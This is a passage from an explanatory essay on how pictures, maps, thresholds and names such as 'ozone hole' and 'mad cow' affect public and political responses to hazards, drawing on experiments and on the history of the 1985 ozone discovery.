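| Vivid, with clashing images | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, with fitting images | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

Images that fit the argument added 0.74 points to the strong arguments but only 0.23 to the weak ones. They seem to have worked by getting students to think about the argument, which helps only if the argument is good. Images that clashed with the argument made the strong arguments less convincing and the weak ones slightly more so, as if students had stopped noticing which arguments were strong.

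On this account, vividness works best for people who already have a good case. The evidence for this is modest. Among all the students, the only statistically clear difference was between the two vivid versions. Each differed clearly from the plain version only among students whose questionnaire answers suggested they did not particularly enjoy thinking. Blondé and Girandola found no sign across 31 experiments that images that fit the message change attitudes more than images that clash with it. Their estimate was very imprecise (between −0.21 and 0.39), so the difference could be as large as the whole average effect of vividness.

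The distinction is still useful for judging pictures of a hazard. A map that colours the region of missing ozone makes the main point vivid, whereas a photograph of penguins beside the same report would make a side detail vivid. Some readers might then remember the penguins instead of the ozone.

### Brain scans beside scientific claims

Brain scans are a good comparison for ozone maps because both use bright colours to display measurements that most viewers cannot check. According to *Empirical neuroenchantment*, McCabe and Castel found in 2008 that people saw more scientific merit in a piece of cognitive research when it came with a colourful brain scan than when it came with a bar graph or only text. Lawyers and scientists worried that such scans would mislead juries.

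*Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists Michael and colleagues (2013) among several teams that failed to reproduce the result. Experiments with jurors have produced mixed findings.

Written statements about the brain may persuade people in the way that brain images were feared to. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* describes experiments in which Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included an irrelevant statement about the brain. People found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included the statement, but it made no difference to the good ones.

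The failed replications cast serious doubt on the idea that a coloured map makes a scientific claim more believable merely by looking scientific. But McCabe and Castel asked whether the research seemed sound, and readers may still need a picture to look at a report in the first place, or to see why it matters even if they already believe it.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Kurdish boy from Syria, drowned in September 2015 while his family was trying to cross from Turkey to the Greek island of Kos. Photographs of his body on a beach appeared in newspapers around the world. Slovic and colleagues (2017) found that Google searches for "refugees" and "Syria" rose sharply afterwards, and that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*.

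This increase is much larger than the small effects found in the laboratory. Part of the difference is that an experiment measures how people respond to a message they have already received, while the photograph also changed how many people thought about Syrian refugees at all that week. The ratio also depends on the fund's earlier income, because a fund that had been receiving very little can multiply its income many times over with a sum that is tiny compared with a government's budget.

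No control group saw the same news without the photograph. Donors were also responding to days of coverage, politicians' speeches and one another. The photograph clearly started much of this, but the 55-fold increase measures the combined effect of all these influences.

It is also unclear whether the appeal of a single victim explains the surge. According to *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, a central finding of research on giving is that people feel much empathy for individual victims but can remain largely unmoved by catastrophes that affect many. But in the simulated donations reported in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about several. Charities also publish photographs of individual children all the time, and very few of those photographs have had a comparable effect.

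The public became less attentive over time. When 700 refugees drowned on 26 May 2016, less than nine months after Alan Kurdi's death, the news media covered the deaths much less and politicians did not show comparable compassion. *When neoliberals become activists* cites a more hopeful finding that people who had tweeted about Kurdi's death were still expressing solidarity ten weeks later, though they may well have cared more about refugees to begin with.

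The best evidence that the photograph affected a government comes from Canada, where the Kurdi family had hoped to settle. According to *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability*, the photograph made refugees a potent issue in the 2015 federal election and ultimately led to a programme that resettled about 40,000 Syrians over the next two years. Canada also lets private citizens sponsor refugees, and 83 per cent of the sponsors in a survey by Macklin and colleagues said the boy's death had influenced them "very" or "somewhat".

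That figure comes only from people who became sponsors, so it does not show how many of them would have come forward anyway, or how many other Canadians were just as moved and did nothing. The timing was also unusually favourable because an election was weeks away. Parties had to announce a position on refugees, and voters who cared could act on it almost at once. The same photograph a year later might have had much less effect on policy.

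### Pictures that leave people feeling helpless

A picture can convince people that a problem is serious and still make them less likely to act. O'Neill and colleagues (2013) found that pictures of climate change could make viewers feel that the subject was more important but that they were less able to do anything about it. A campaign that measured only concern would miss the second effect and count such a picture as a success.

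Research on frightening messages has similar findings. *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes* concludes that such messages need to include advice on how to respond, because frightened people who see no remedy may deny the problem or distrust whoever raised it. In one study it covers, American undergraduates who watched a video about whaling were more willing to help when the video showed gorier injuries, and also when it showed a Greenpeace crew saving whales.

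Shock alone may be enough to persuade people when the remedy is obvious. British adults who had to divide a donation between two photographs of rhinos gave more to the gorier one. But they were unlikely to feel helpless, because the researchers had already given them a way to help. The result also doesn't show that seeing a gory picture would have made them give more in total.

The warning about CFCs in the 1970s had the advantage that anyone who was worried could stop buying spray cans, but someone looking at a picture of a melting glacier has no equally simple response.

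### Editors and legislators

None of these experiments tested news editors or legislators, and about four fifths of those that Blondé and Girandola pooled used students. The average effect on one reader could overstate or understate the effect in a newsroom or a parliament.

Editorial selection can enlarge a small advantage. Suppose twenty equally good stories compete for one place on a front page, so that each has a 5 per cent chance. If a picture made one story 0.31 standard deviations more appealing to the editor, and appeal were normally distributed, that story's chance would rise to nearly 9 per cent. It would still usually lose, but if it won, everyone who bought the paper would see the picture, including many who would never have looked for news of the hazard.

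A legislator who works on the subject is probably harder to sway directly with vivid information. Smith and Shaffer found that vividness made little difference to students who enjoyed thinking hard, and suggested the same of anyone with a reason to study a message carefully. An official who has spent years on ozone has such a reason, and can read the table. A minister who spends ten minutes on it may be more like the average student. Whatever the minister's reaction, a lack of votes may prevent action, or voters' demands may prompt it.

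Politicians could also act because they overestimate how much a picture affects other people. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments by Collins and colleagues (1988) in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, although the vivid messages had not changed their attitudes any more. If editors and politicians make the same mistake, an editor might print a photograph and a politician may promise action before any voters have asked for it. The image could then influence policy while persuading hardly anybody. This is conjecture, but it means that weak effects in the laboratory cannot rule out a strong political effect, just as a photograph's fame cannot establish one. For any particular treaty, the dates and records of the negotiations are better evidence of an image's influence than effect sizes from experiments on students.

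## How ozone readings became a map with a hole in it

In May 1985, *Nature* printed a graph of the Antarctic ozone loss that attracted little notice outside science. That November, the *New York Times* printed a satellite map of the same loss, and the map became one of the best-known pictures of environmental damage. Comparing the two gives only a rough idea of what a picture adds, because much else had also changed by November.

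### The graph from Halley Bay

The British announcement was sober. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) wrote that spring ozone values in Antarctica "have now fallen considerably". They put more effort into the figures than into the wording. In *A visual history of the ozone hole*, the historian Grevsmühl (2017) treats the figures as arguments in their own right, which Farman meant even a lay reader to grasp at a glance.

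One figure plots the average ozone above Halley Bay in October, the southern spring, for each year from 1957 to 1984. The values drop steeply from the late 1970s. The February averages, plotted underneath, show no such drop. This helps rule out a faulty instrument, since one that had started to read low should have done so in February too.

The October averages alone do not show how unusual the recent values were, so Farman invented another kind of graph for the paper. Its lines mark the highest and lowest values the station recorded at each time of year between 1957 and 1973, forming what he called an "envelope" around the normal readings. It also shows the average for 1980–84 and a cross for each day of October 1984. The recent October values lie well below the envelope, so readers can see without knowing any statistics that the old record contains nothing like them.

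The decline looked steep partly because of the graph's layout. Shanklin had drafted the October graph with a much longer year axis, which spread the points out and made the fall look smoother. The published version squeezed the years together. Halving the width of a graph doubles the slope of every line on it without changing the values plotted.

The October graph also plotted the two main CFCs, with their amounts increasing downwards, so that the CFCs and the ozone appeared to move together. CFCs were a reasonable guess at the cause, but two matching curves could not establish it. Chemists did not propose until 1986 that polar stratospheric clouds played a crucial role, and NASA's research flights in 1987 supplied the definitive evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

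The British paper shocked atmospheric scientists, but Grevsmühl finds that relatively few news outlets noticed the work and even fewer noticed the graphs. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, by contrast, says the paper came as a considerable shock to the world. Grevsmühl attributes the limited coverage partly to the graphs' local view. The British were measuring ozone at only two places in the region, one of which happened to lie almost at the centre of the loss. Newspaper readers could not tell from the graphs whether the damage covered one bay or a continent.

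### The readings that NASA flagged

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole sunlit Earth since late 1978, yet a small British group published first. A popular explanation is that NASA's software had rejected the low values as errors and nobody knew until the British paper sent NASA back to its records. IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) recounts a version in which modern statistical methods suppressed the discovery. A teaching text, Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, tells students that the scientists had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

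*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), by two NASA scientists who worked with the data, gives a different account. The satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and software converted this to an amount of ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 DU. The software could not reliably convert readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. The climate-science blog RealClimate gives the lower cut-off as 180 DU.

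Slow computers kept the processing about nine months behind, so the team didn't start on the data for October 1983 until June 1984 (August, according to RealClimate). Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the anomaly over Antarctica within hours. The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. Then they looked up the ground readings from the South Pole, which were around 300 DU, about twice the satellite's values.

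The South Pole station's ozone readings conflicted with the satellite's because the station's staff had apparently read the wrong channels on their instrument. The group responsible withdrew the figures in 1986. Readings from Halley Bay could have resolved the conflict, but the international data centre did not have them. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent NASA new readings, which agreed with the satellite. That December the NASA team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, but the British paper came out before the conference took place.

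Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman remembered the episode less kindly. In an interview quoted by RealClimate, he said that NASA had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data while "no-one was looking at it". But he also said that NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985 and had not deleted the readings. NASA submitted its conference summary in December 1984, so it could not have learned of the ozone loss from the British paper, which was published the following May. The popular story is therefore wrong to claim that NASA threw the data away and that the British paper prompted the discovery.

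The story is right that expectations built into the software caused delay. Its profiles described the ozone layer as scientists had known it, so it handled the most important readings worst. Poor communication may have caused a longer delay. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 DU. The centre worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there passed the question to the satellite team in Maryland.

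Still, a prompt answer might not have helped much. The satellite team had not yet processed that spring's data, and satellites had occasionally recorded values near 200 DU over Antarctica since 1970, so a low reading by itself was not surprising. Few people took notice when the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low values at a conference in 1984. His special observations covered only one year, while the Halley record went back to 1957 and was long enough to show that ozone was falling.

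### From 140,000 readings to a picture

Before NASA could map the lowest readings, it had to convert them to ozone amounts. The team made new profiles by extending the pattern of its 200 and 250 DU profiles to lower amounts. The first maps were therefore somewhat inaccurate in the middle of the hole, but Bhartia and McPeters show that a later map of the same day, made with better profiles, has much the same pattern.

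Each of NASA's ozone maps combined about 140,000 readings from one day. NASA drew contour lines through points of equal ozone, as a hiking map does for points of equal height. Over Antarctica these lines closed into rings, so viewers could see a single object with an inside and an outside, which they could not see in a column of figures.

NASA then gave each range of values a false colour. The earliest maps used light blue for plentiful ozone and yellow and red for severe loss. Most maps today use red and pink for high values and blue and purple for low ones, so the hole has gone from red to blue only because the colour scale changed.

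The satellite could not measure ozone in the polar night, and some orbits produced no usable data. The colours still cover the hemisphere without a break, which suggests that it measured everywhere. In its online maps for November 1985, NASA fills gaps in the data with estimates that combine observations with a computer model of the atmosphere.

Later versions of the map show the data on half a globe, as if the viewer were looking at Antarctica from space. Grevsmühl connects this view with the "Blue Marble", the photograph of the whole Earth that Apollo 17 astronauts took in 1972. He argues that NASA turned a local loss into a global threat by fitting its data to an image people already knew. The map also showed how far the loss extended, which the graph did not.

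A single map can't show whether the hole is new. NASA's presentation in Prague therefore paired maps of 3 October 1979 and 3 October 1983, which showed that ozone had fallen greatly over Antarctica but had not visibly changed nearer the equator. NASA later joined its daily maps for 1978–88 into a video, in which the hole opened and closed every year and grew over the decade. Unlike the Halley graph, which showed only the trend, a sequence of maps can also show where the ozone was lost.

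The map was first shown publicly at the Prague conference in August 1985. Later that month scientists discussed it at a meeting in Salzburg, where Sherwood Rowland, co-author of the 1974 warning, borrowed a copy. He passed it to the *New York Times*, which published its article on page B21 on 7 November. According to Grevsmühl, the newspaper used a simplified contour map with a glaring black hole. The false colours that people now associate with the hole can therefore have had little to do with how its first newspaper readers reacted.

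The map succeeded where the graph had failed, but perhaps not only because it was a map. By November NASA had confirmed the British result, experts had debated it at two meetings, and a famous chemist had brought it to a reporter. A graph with the same backing might have made the newspaper too. The map also left out the CFCs, which the British had included. Grevsmühl points out that none of NASA's ozone maps showed these chemicals or the places that emitted them, so viewers could see where the damage was but not who had caused it.

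### The 220 DU line

The first maps had several contour lines, and any of them could have served as the edge of the hole. The convention of measuring the hole's area inside the 220 DU line dates from 1990. One reason for it is that no lower values were found before 1979. NASA's *Ozonewatch 2021* (2022) gives a second reason, that direct measurements over Antarctica show that values below 220 DU result from chlorine and bromine compounds. Newman, Kawa and Nash (2004), in *On the size of the Antarctic ozone hole*, add that ozone changes steeply from place to place at this line.

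The claim about the years before 1979 needs qualifying because satellites recorded readings near 200 DU from 1970 onwards. Scientists at the time could not tell whether those readings were real or errors. The steepness is a better reason for choosing the 220 DU line, as the invented figures in the table show. They assume that ozone is lowest at the centre of a round hole and rises by the same amounts in every direction. The third column shades each reading in proportion, from white at 340 DU to black at 150 DU, and the last column splits the readings at 220 DU.

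| Distance from centre (km) | Ozone (DU) | Continuous shading | Split at 220 DU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 340 | 0% black | white |
| 4,000 | 325 | 8% | white |
| 3,500 | 310 | 16% | white |
| 3,000 | 290 | 26% | white |
| 2,500 | 265 | 39% | white |
| 2,000 | 235 | 55% | white |
| 1,500 | 205 | 71% | black |
| 1,000 | 180 | 84% | black |
| 500 | 160 | 95% | black |
| 0 | 150 | 100% | black |

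With continuous shading, the map darkens gradually towards the centre and has no obvious edge. Splitting the readings into two shades produces a solid black disc. This shows the modest difference between 235 and 205 DU as the greatest possible contrast and hides the much larger difference between 340 and 235 DU.

The size of the hole depends on which ozone level the mapmaker chooses as its edge. If ozone changes evenly between neighbouring readings, it reaches 220 DU at 1,750 km from the centre, and a hole with its edge there covers about 9.6 million square kilometres (π × 1,750²). An edge at 200 DU would reduce the area to 6.2 million, and one at 240 DU would increase it to 13.6 million.

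If ozone instead rises from 180 DU at 1,500 km to 300 DU at 2,000 km, all three lines fall within that 500 km band, and the choice among them matters much less.

| Line | Area with a gradual slope (million km²) | Area with a steep slope (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 DU | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 218 DU | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 220 DU | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| 240 DU | 13.6 | 9.6 |

The 218 DU line comes from a NASA page, *Maximum Ozone Hole Extent (1980-2004)*, which counts values of 218 DU or lower as the hole. That choice changes the area by only 4 per cent, even on the gradual slope. The page's rule of mapping every spot that fell below the line on at least one day of the year probably matters more. Because the hole moves and changes shape, the marked region can be larger than the hole was on any single day.

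The area can also change much faster than the ozone does. If every reading on the gradual slope fell by 20 DU, ozone would drop by 6 to 13 per cent, depending on the place, but the hole would grow by about 42 per cent. Moving the line up to 240 would enlarge the hole by the same amount. The actual hole grew from almost nothing in 1979 to over 24 million square kilometres, according to *What controls the size of the Antarctic ozone hole?* (2002). That growth was real, but any increase looks enormous when the area starts near zero.

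A threshold can also give a gradual decline a starting date. NOAA reports average ozone at the South Pole of 313 DU for 1962–73 and 245 DU after 1979. It dates ozone-hole conditions there from 1979, when ozone first dropped below 220 DU. A threshold of 240 DU might well have given an earlier date.

The hole's area also leaves out its depth, or how little ozone remains. NASA Earth Observatory records a minimum of 100 DU on 4 October 2008, but a region at 100 DU adds no more to the area than an equal region at 219 DU. Scientists can include depth by calculating the mass of missing ozone, but that is harder to picture than a hole three times the size of a country.

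### Whether the lake froze

A team at Princeton University used lakes to test the idea that a yes-or-no division makes change look more dramatic. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account, traces the project to Lake Carnegie in Princeton, where residents used to skate but ice had not formed for several winters in a row. The researchers wondered whether people would notice lost ice more readily than slightly warmer winters.

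Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, recruited 799 Americans online and kept 766 after attention checks. Each participant read about a fictional town and saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019. The graph showed 379 of them the average winter temperature each year and the other 387 only whether the town's lake had frozen. The researchers made 18 graphs of each kind, in pairs whose data correlated equally strongly with time. Participants rated three things from 1 to 10.

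| Question | Temperature graph | Lake-freezing graph |
|---|---|---|
| How much has climate change affected the town? | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| How much has the temperature changed? | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| How much has the frequency of freezing changed? | 6.4 | 7.5 |

People who saw freezing records instead of temperatures thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures themselves. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), gives the effect as *d* = 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. This means a random person from the freezing group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time. The result held in a repeat with 440 people and in another test that added a trend line to the temperature graph. It also held with records from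 five real lakes, where the ratings for the effect of climate change were 7.8 against 6.7, though the team had picked the lakes with the strongest trends.

Liu and colleagues think that people see a sudden shift in yes-or-no data even when the underlying change is gradual. In a second experiment, 73 per cent of people shown a freezing graph reported such a shift, compared with 56 per cent of those shown a temperature graph. The researchers built no sudden shift into any graph, but they defined a shift loosely, as a point with a pronounced deviation from the usual pattern, so one unusually warm winter might qualify. People who reported a shift also rated the effect of climate change higher (7.65 against 6.7), but this may only mean that those who perceived a bigger change were more likely to call it sudden.

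The team also built a statistical model that looks for the year in which a series switched from one steady state to another. It starts by treating every year as equally likely and then calculates:

P(switch after year *i*, given the data) ∝ P(data up to *i*, given the old state) × P(data after *i*, given the new state)

In the model, a state is a fixed chance of freezing each winter for a lake, or a fixed average with some random scatter for temperature. The model's estimate of when the switch happened usually covered fewer years with the freezing data. With temperatures, ordinary scatter could account for much of a gradual rise. Liu and colleagues conclude that even an ideal reasoner would be prone to the illusion. This goes too far, because the model as they describe it assumes that a switch happened and estimates only when. An ideal reasoner would also consider the possibility that there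 was no switch.

The higher ratings may also reflect what a frozen lake means to people. A town that can no longer skate has lost more than one whose average winter temperature has gradually risen, so it may be sensible to say that climate change has affected it more. The team partly tested this with 200 people by relabelling the same yes-or-no graph as above or below 29 °F. The temperature label made some difference when the trend was unclear, but little when it was clear. This favours the team's explanation, though one experiment of this size is fairly weak support.

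The 29 °F experiment is also the closest of these to the ozone map, because 220 DU, like 29 °F, is a line on a scale that most people have no feeling for. The resemblance is loose, though, because the lake graphs divided years rather than places, and the survey took about two minutes and measured participants' impressions, not their support for any policy. The main comparison also used two different kinds of data with similar trends. A direct test would show everyone the same ozone readings, shaded continuously for one group and split at 220 DU for the other, and ask how much ozone was left in the dark region. In the invented example, the answer is between 150 and 220 DU, around half to two thirds of the amount at the outer edge, but people shown a solid black disc might well guess that there was none.

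## What a name adds to a measurement

The word "hole" can mislead in the same way as a solid black disc, because most people think of a hole as a place where something is completely missing. The British scientists who announced the ozone loss in May 1985 wrote instead of "large losses of total ozone", and a loss can be partial. Six months later a newspaper called it a hole, and few people now know it by any other name.

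### Who called it a hole

Sullivan (1985) used the word "hole" in *Low Ozone Level Found Above Antarctica*, published in the *New York Times* on 7 November, though the headline had milder wording. RealClimate calls this the first public use and credits Sherwood Rowland with coining the term some months earlier. It cites no document for the coinage, but Rowland is a plausible candidate because, by most accounts, he gave the newspaper its map.

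The other candidate is Donald Heath, who led the science team for the satellite's ozone instruments and organised the Salzburg meeting where Rowland borrowed the map. In some accounts, Heath himself gave the map to Sullivan, and historians have suggested that either Rowland or Heath probably proposed the word along with it. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked with Heath, don't credit anyone with the name.

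Joseph Farman thought the name began with a journalist's question. In a British Library interview quoted by a reader of RealClimate, he recalled that NASA had issued a press release with its maps in October 1985. He supposed that reporters in Washington must have asked about the maps and somebody answered that it looked like a hole. He believed the word had appeared in the *Washington Post* and said that "no-one quite owns up to it". But Farman was in Cambridge at the time and gave the interview 25 years later. His "must have" suggests he was working out what had probably happened rather than remembering it.

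It is clearer when the name became public than who thought of it. The word was in print by 7 November 1985, and an earlier article in the *Washington Post* would move that date back by only a few weeks. Rowland seems the most likely source, though the evidence for him is weak. Several people may also have used the word independently, because "hole" is an obvious name for a dark patch inside a set of closed contour lines. Grevsmühl argues that the contour lines made it possible to speak of a hole at all.

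In the 1930s the geophysicist Sydney Chapman had already discussed making a hole in the ozone so that astronomers could observe the ultraviolet light it normally blocks. People came to see such a hole as a threat only once they thought of the ozone layer as protection.

Scientists also used the word "hole", which appears several times in the international ozone assessment of 1986. That year the *New York Times* ran the headline "Hole in Ozone over South Pole Worries Scientists" on the first page of a section, while the 1985 article had been on page B21.

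### A loss and a hole

Calling a loss a "hole" turns a change in an amount into a thing in a place, with an edge and a size, that can grow or close. To understand a loss, a reader has to know what the amount was before, but can understand that a hole in something protective is bad without knowing the normal value.

NASA Earth Observatory describes "hole" as a metaphor that lets scientists talk about the size and depth of the area where ozone is below 220 Dobson units (DU). On the worst day of 1979, the lowest reading was 194 DU, and the hole was a fairly small patch around the Antarctic Peninsula and the Weddell Sea. In 2008, the lowest reading was 100 DU. The change is easier to picture as a hole that spread over nearly all of Antarctica and reached towards South America.

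The metaphor is wrong about the total ozone overhead, which never falls to zero. A reading of 100 DU still represents a layer 1 mm thick, compared with about 3 mm in a normal Antarctic spring. The encyclopedia entry *Ozone Hole* (2019) describes a seasonal thinning rather than an actual hole. Science News Explores' *Ozone hits a new low* (2011) reports that when researchers announced an "Arctic ozone hole" that year, some colleagues disliked the term because some ozone remained.

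The word "hole" is closer to the truth at particular heights. According to NOAA's *Twenty Questions*, chemical reactions destroy all the ozone in a band several kilometres deep. A balloon rising over the South Pole in early October 2001 passed through such a band, with ozone remaining above and below it. This gap in the ozone layer is real but horizontal, so sunlight passing through it also crosses the remaining ozone.

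The word also exaggerates the radiation less than it exaggerates the loss of ozone, because each additional millimetre of ozone blocks the same fraction of the ultraviolet light that reaches it. If the fraction of light that gets through 300 DU is *T*, the fraction that gets through 100 DU is the cube root of *T*:

fraction through 100 DU = *T*^(1/3)

At a wavelength where 300 DU of ozone lets through 1 per cent of the light, 100 DU would let through about 22 per cent. Losing two thirds of the ozone would therefore make the ultraviolet light at that wavelength more than twenty times as strong. At a wavelength where 300 DU lets through half the light, the same loss would only raise the share from 50 to 79 per cent. "Thinning" is the more accurate word for the gas, since a third of it would remain, but it could lead a reader to underestimate the increase in the most strongly absorbed rays.

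### Ungar's argument

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar offered the best-known explanation of why the name worked in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000). He asked why the public had come to understand and worry about the ozone hole but not climate change.

1. Most people know very little atmospheric science and have little reason to learn any. The growth of specialist knowledge makes this worse, because there is more and more for everybody else to be ignorant of.
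2. People can still grasp a new hazard quickly if it resembles something they know from popular culture. Ungar called such a comparison a bridging metaphor.
3. The ozone layer is a shield, and the hole is a breach in it. Anyone who had watched spaceships lose their shields in science fiction already knew what that meant.
4. Dangerous rays come through the breach. In a passage quoted by Bonta (2023), Ungar called this a "penetration" metaphor, in which the hole exposes the Earth to more "lethal rays".
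5. The rays cause skin cancer, a disease that people already know and fear.
6. People therefore saw an immediate and concrete risk that mattered in everyday life, which Ungar called a "hot crisis", and this gave them a reason to learn more.

Global warming, he argued, had no bridging metaphor and never became a hot crisis for long, even during the hot American summer of 1988.

The claim that global warming had no such metaphor is too strong. "Greenhouse effect" is a comparison with something familiar, and the FrameWorks Institute (2016), an American group that studies public communication, advises campaigners to describe carbon dioxide as a blanket that traps heat. But people use greenhouses to help plants grow and blankets to keep comfortable, so neither comparison suggests a threat, whereas a shield with a hole in it does. Ungar's argument holds if he meant that global warming lacked a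 metaphor that was both familiar and alarming.

His comparison also involves only two hazards, which differed in many ways besides their names. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, notes that campaigners had linked the ozone problem to the spray can, which people could easily give up, and that CFCs came from a few companies, which could make money from the substitutes. Ungar himself attributed part of the result to a rapid series of surprising events that kept ozone in the news. With two cases and at least four possible explanations, nobody can tell how much of the result came from the metaphor.

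The 1970s offer a partial test of what the image of a hole added, because the ozone warning already included the shield, the rays and skin cancer, but not yet a hole. That warning was enough for many consumers to give up spray cans and for three countries to ban most of them, so the earlier parts of the metaphor evidently had some force by themselves. The hole may have added to that force by presenting the shield as already broken, rather than as something that might wear thin one day.

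### The word without the map, and without cancer

Sullivan's article introduced the word and the map to the public together, so at first no readers had one without the other. Later coverage partly separates them. Between May 1985 and September 1987, *New Scientist* published many articles on ozone, all of which took the danger seriously, but it never printed a picture of the hole. This shows that journalists could tell the story without the map. It doesn't show that the word would have been enough for everyone, because the magazine's readers were unusually interested in science.

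The word could also inspire pictures. A cover of the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* showed a black hole in a blue sky and a giant spray can, under the headline "The Ozone Hole". Schröder, in *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*, dates the cover to late November 1987 and considers it the moment when the German public first understood how serious the situation was. The artist drew the metaphor without the measurements, and included the spray can, which showed viewers what to blame. NASA's maps did not show a culprit.

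The map seems less likely to have succeeded without the word. A short name lets people refer to a picture when they cannot show it. Without one, a reader who wanted to mention the map to a friend would have had to describe it, and a radio presenter could not have used it. This argument rests on convenience, though, and no experiment has tested it on ozone.

It is unclear whether the word "hole" would have worked without the link to skin cancer, which makes the hole a danger to the person reading about it. In an account published by UKRI, Shanklin, of the British team, credits both the picture and the link with cancer for the speed of the political response. He is a well-placed witness, but he saw only one case, and both were present in it, so his account can't separate their effects.

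Every summer, scientists map the "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico, an area of water with too little oxygen for most fish to survive. The name is at least as grim as "ozone hole", and the map has the same kind of edge, drawn at a chosen level of oxygen, but the dead zone has never been nearly as famous. This fits Ungar's argument, since the dead zone does not give anybody cancer. The comparison is rough, however, because the dead zone is also a regional problem with an awkward cause, fertiliser from farms across half the United States.

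### The belief that the hole warms the planet

The "hole" metaphor helped people understand ozone loss, but it also seems to have led many of them to misunderstand climate change. If the sky has a hole, it is natural to suppose that extra heat comes in through it. NCSE's *Misconception Monday*, from an American group that supports science teaching, calls this explanation of global warming intuitive and very wrong.

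Meira Cartea collected seven Spanish surveys that asked whether "climate change is a consequence of the hole in the ozone layer". In 2000, 59 per cent of respondents called this completely or probably true. In 2013, 71.1 per cent did, in a survey that interviewed 1,300 adults face to face and had a sampling error of ±2.7 points. He summarises the share as eight in ten, which is higher than the survey figures he gives.

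An increase of twelve points is too large to be sampling error, but different organisations ran the earlier and later surveys, which could explain part of it. The question probably also overstates how many people hold the belief firmly. Suppose 40 per cent of people think the hole causes climate change, and half of the remaining 60 per cent don't know but answer "probably true" because it sounds right. The survey would then find 70 per cent agreeing. An open question about what causes climate change would be a better test. Meira Cartea cites a 2010 comparison across countries that found the confusion fading, though he disputes this for Spain.

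The belief is physically wrong because the extra sunlight that gets through is ultraviolet, a small part of the sun's energy, while the warming comes from gases that keep heat from escaping. RealClimate lists the idea that heat enters through the hole among the false links between ozone loss and climate change. Real links between the two make the confusion harder to correct. CFCs are themselves greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere even as it warms the air below, and the colder air slows the recovery of ozone over the poles. The ozone hole has also strengthened the westerly winds around Antarctica.

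The name "ozone hole" is probably only partly to blame for the confusion between ozone depletion and climate change. Some students would have mixed them up even if the phenomenon had been called "seasonal ozone depletion", because both problems involve invisible gases that people release into the air, and NCSE points out that schools often skip both or teach them together in a hurry. But the specific idea that heat comes in through an opening depends on the image of a hole, and the word "losses" probably wouldn't have suggested it. Meira Cartea thinks that people who learned about climate change a few years after the ozone hole saved effort by reusing the explanation they already had. They apparently also carried over the health risk, since much of the Spanish public regards cancer as the main threat that climate change poses to health.

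Someone who believes the hole causes warming may think that avoiding spray cans will help, or that the problem is nearly over because the ozone layer is recovering. But that person at least believes that human pollution is changing the climate. Meira Cartea does not claim to know whether the confusion has done more harm than good. The FrameWorks Institute recommends the blanket image partly to correct the confusion, since a thicker blanket, unlike a hole, warms the planet by keeping heat in.

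### "Mad cow" and beef in France

Newspapers used several names at once for bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. This makes BSE more informative about the effect of different names than the ozone hole, which had only one. People can catch a human form of the disease, a variant of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, by eating infected beef.

In *Emotional and Deliberative Reactions to a Public Crisis* (2005), the psychologists Marwan Sinaceur, Chip Heath and Steve Cole compared French newspaper coverage with beef consumption month by month. People ate less beef after months in which many articles used the name "mad cow", but not after months in which many used the scientific names. The government agency dealing with the disease instead responded to coverage that used the scientific names. "Mad cow" was two to four times as common as the scientific names.

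The agency's response is especially relevant to claims about policy because it suggests that a name can influence the public without directly influencing officials. But nobody assigned the names to the articles at random. An editor may choose "mad cow" for a story about a dying teenager and "BSE" for one about a new testing rule. Shoppers would then react to the first story and officials to the second even if the names made no difference. Five years of monthly figures also give only sixty observations.

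Sinaceur and his colleagues therefore added a laboratory study in which they controlled which name people read. People who read "mad cow" based their choices on their emotional reactions alone, while those who read a scientific name also considered how likely they thought the danger was. This is better evidence that the name itself matters, though the choices had no real consequences for the participants. The frightened shoppers were not necessarily wrong, since beef was easy to replace and the size of the risk was still unknown.

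### "Global warming", "climate change" and "climate crisis"

Survey researchers can randomly assign the name each person sees, which removes the problem of editors' choices. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real. One version of the question used "global warming" and spoke of the world's temperature "going up", while the other used "climate change" and spoke of it "changing". About 68 per cent of those asked about "global warming" thought it was real, compared with about 74 per cent of those asked about "climate change".

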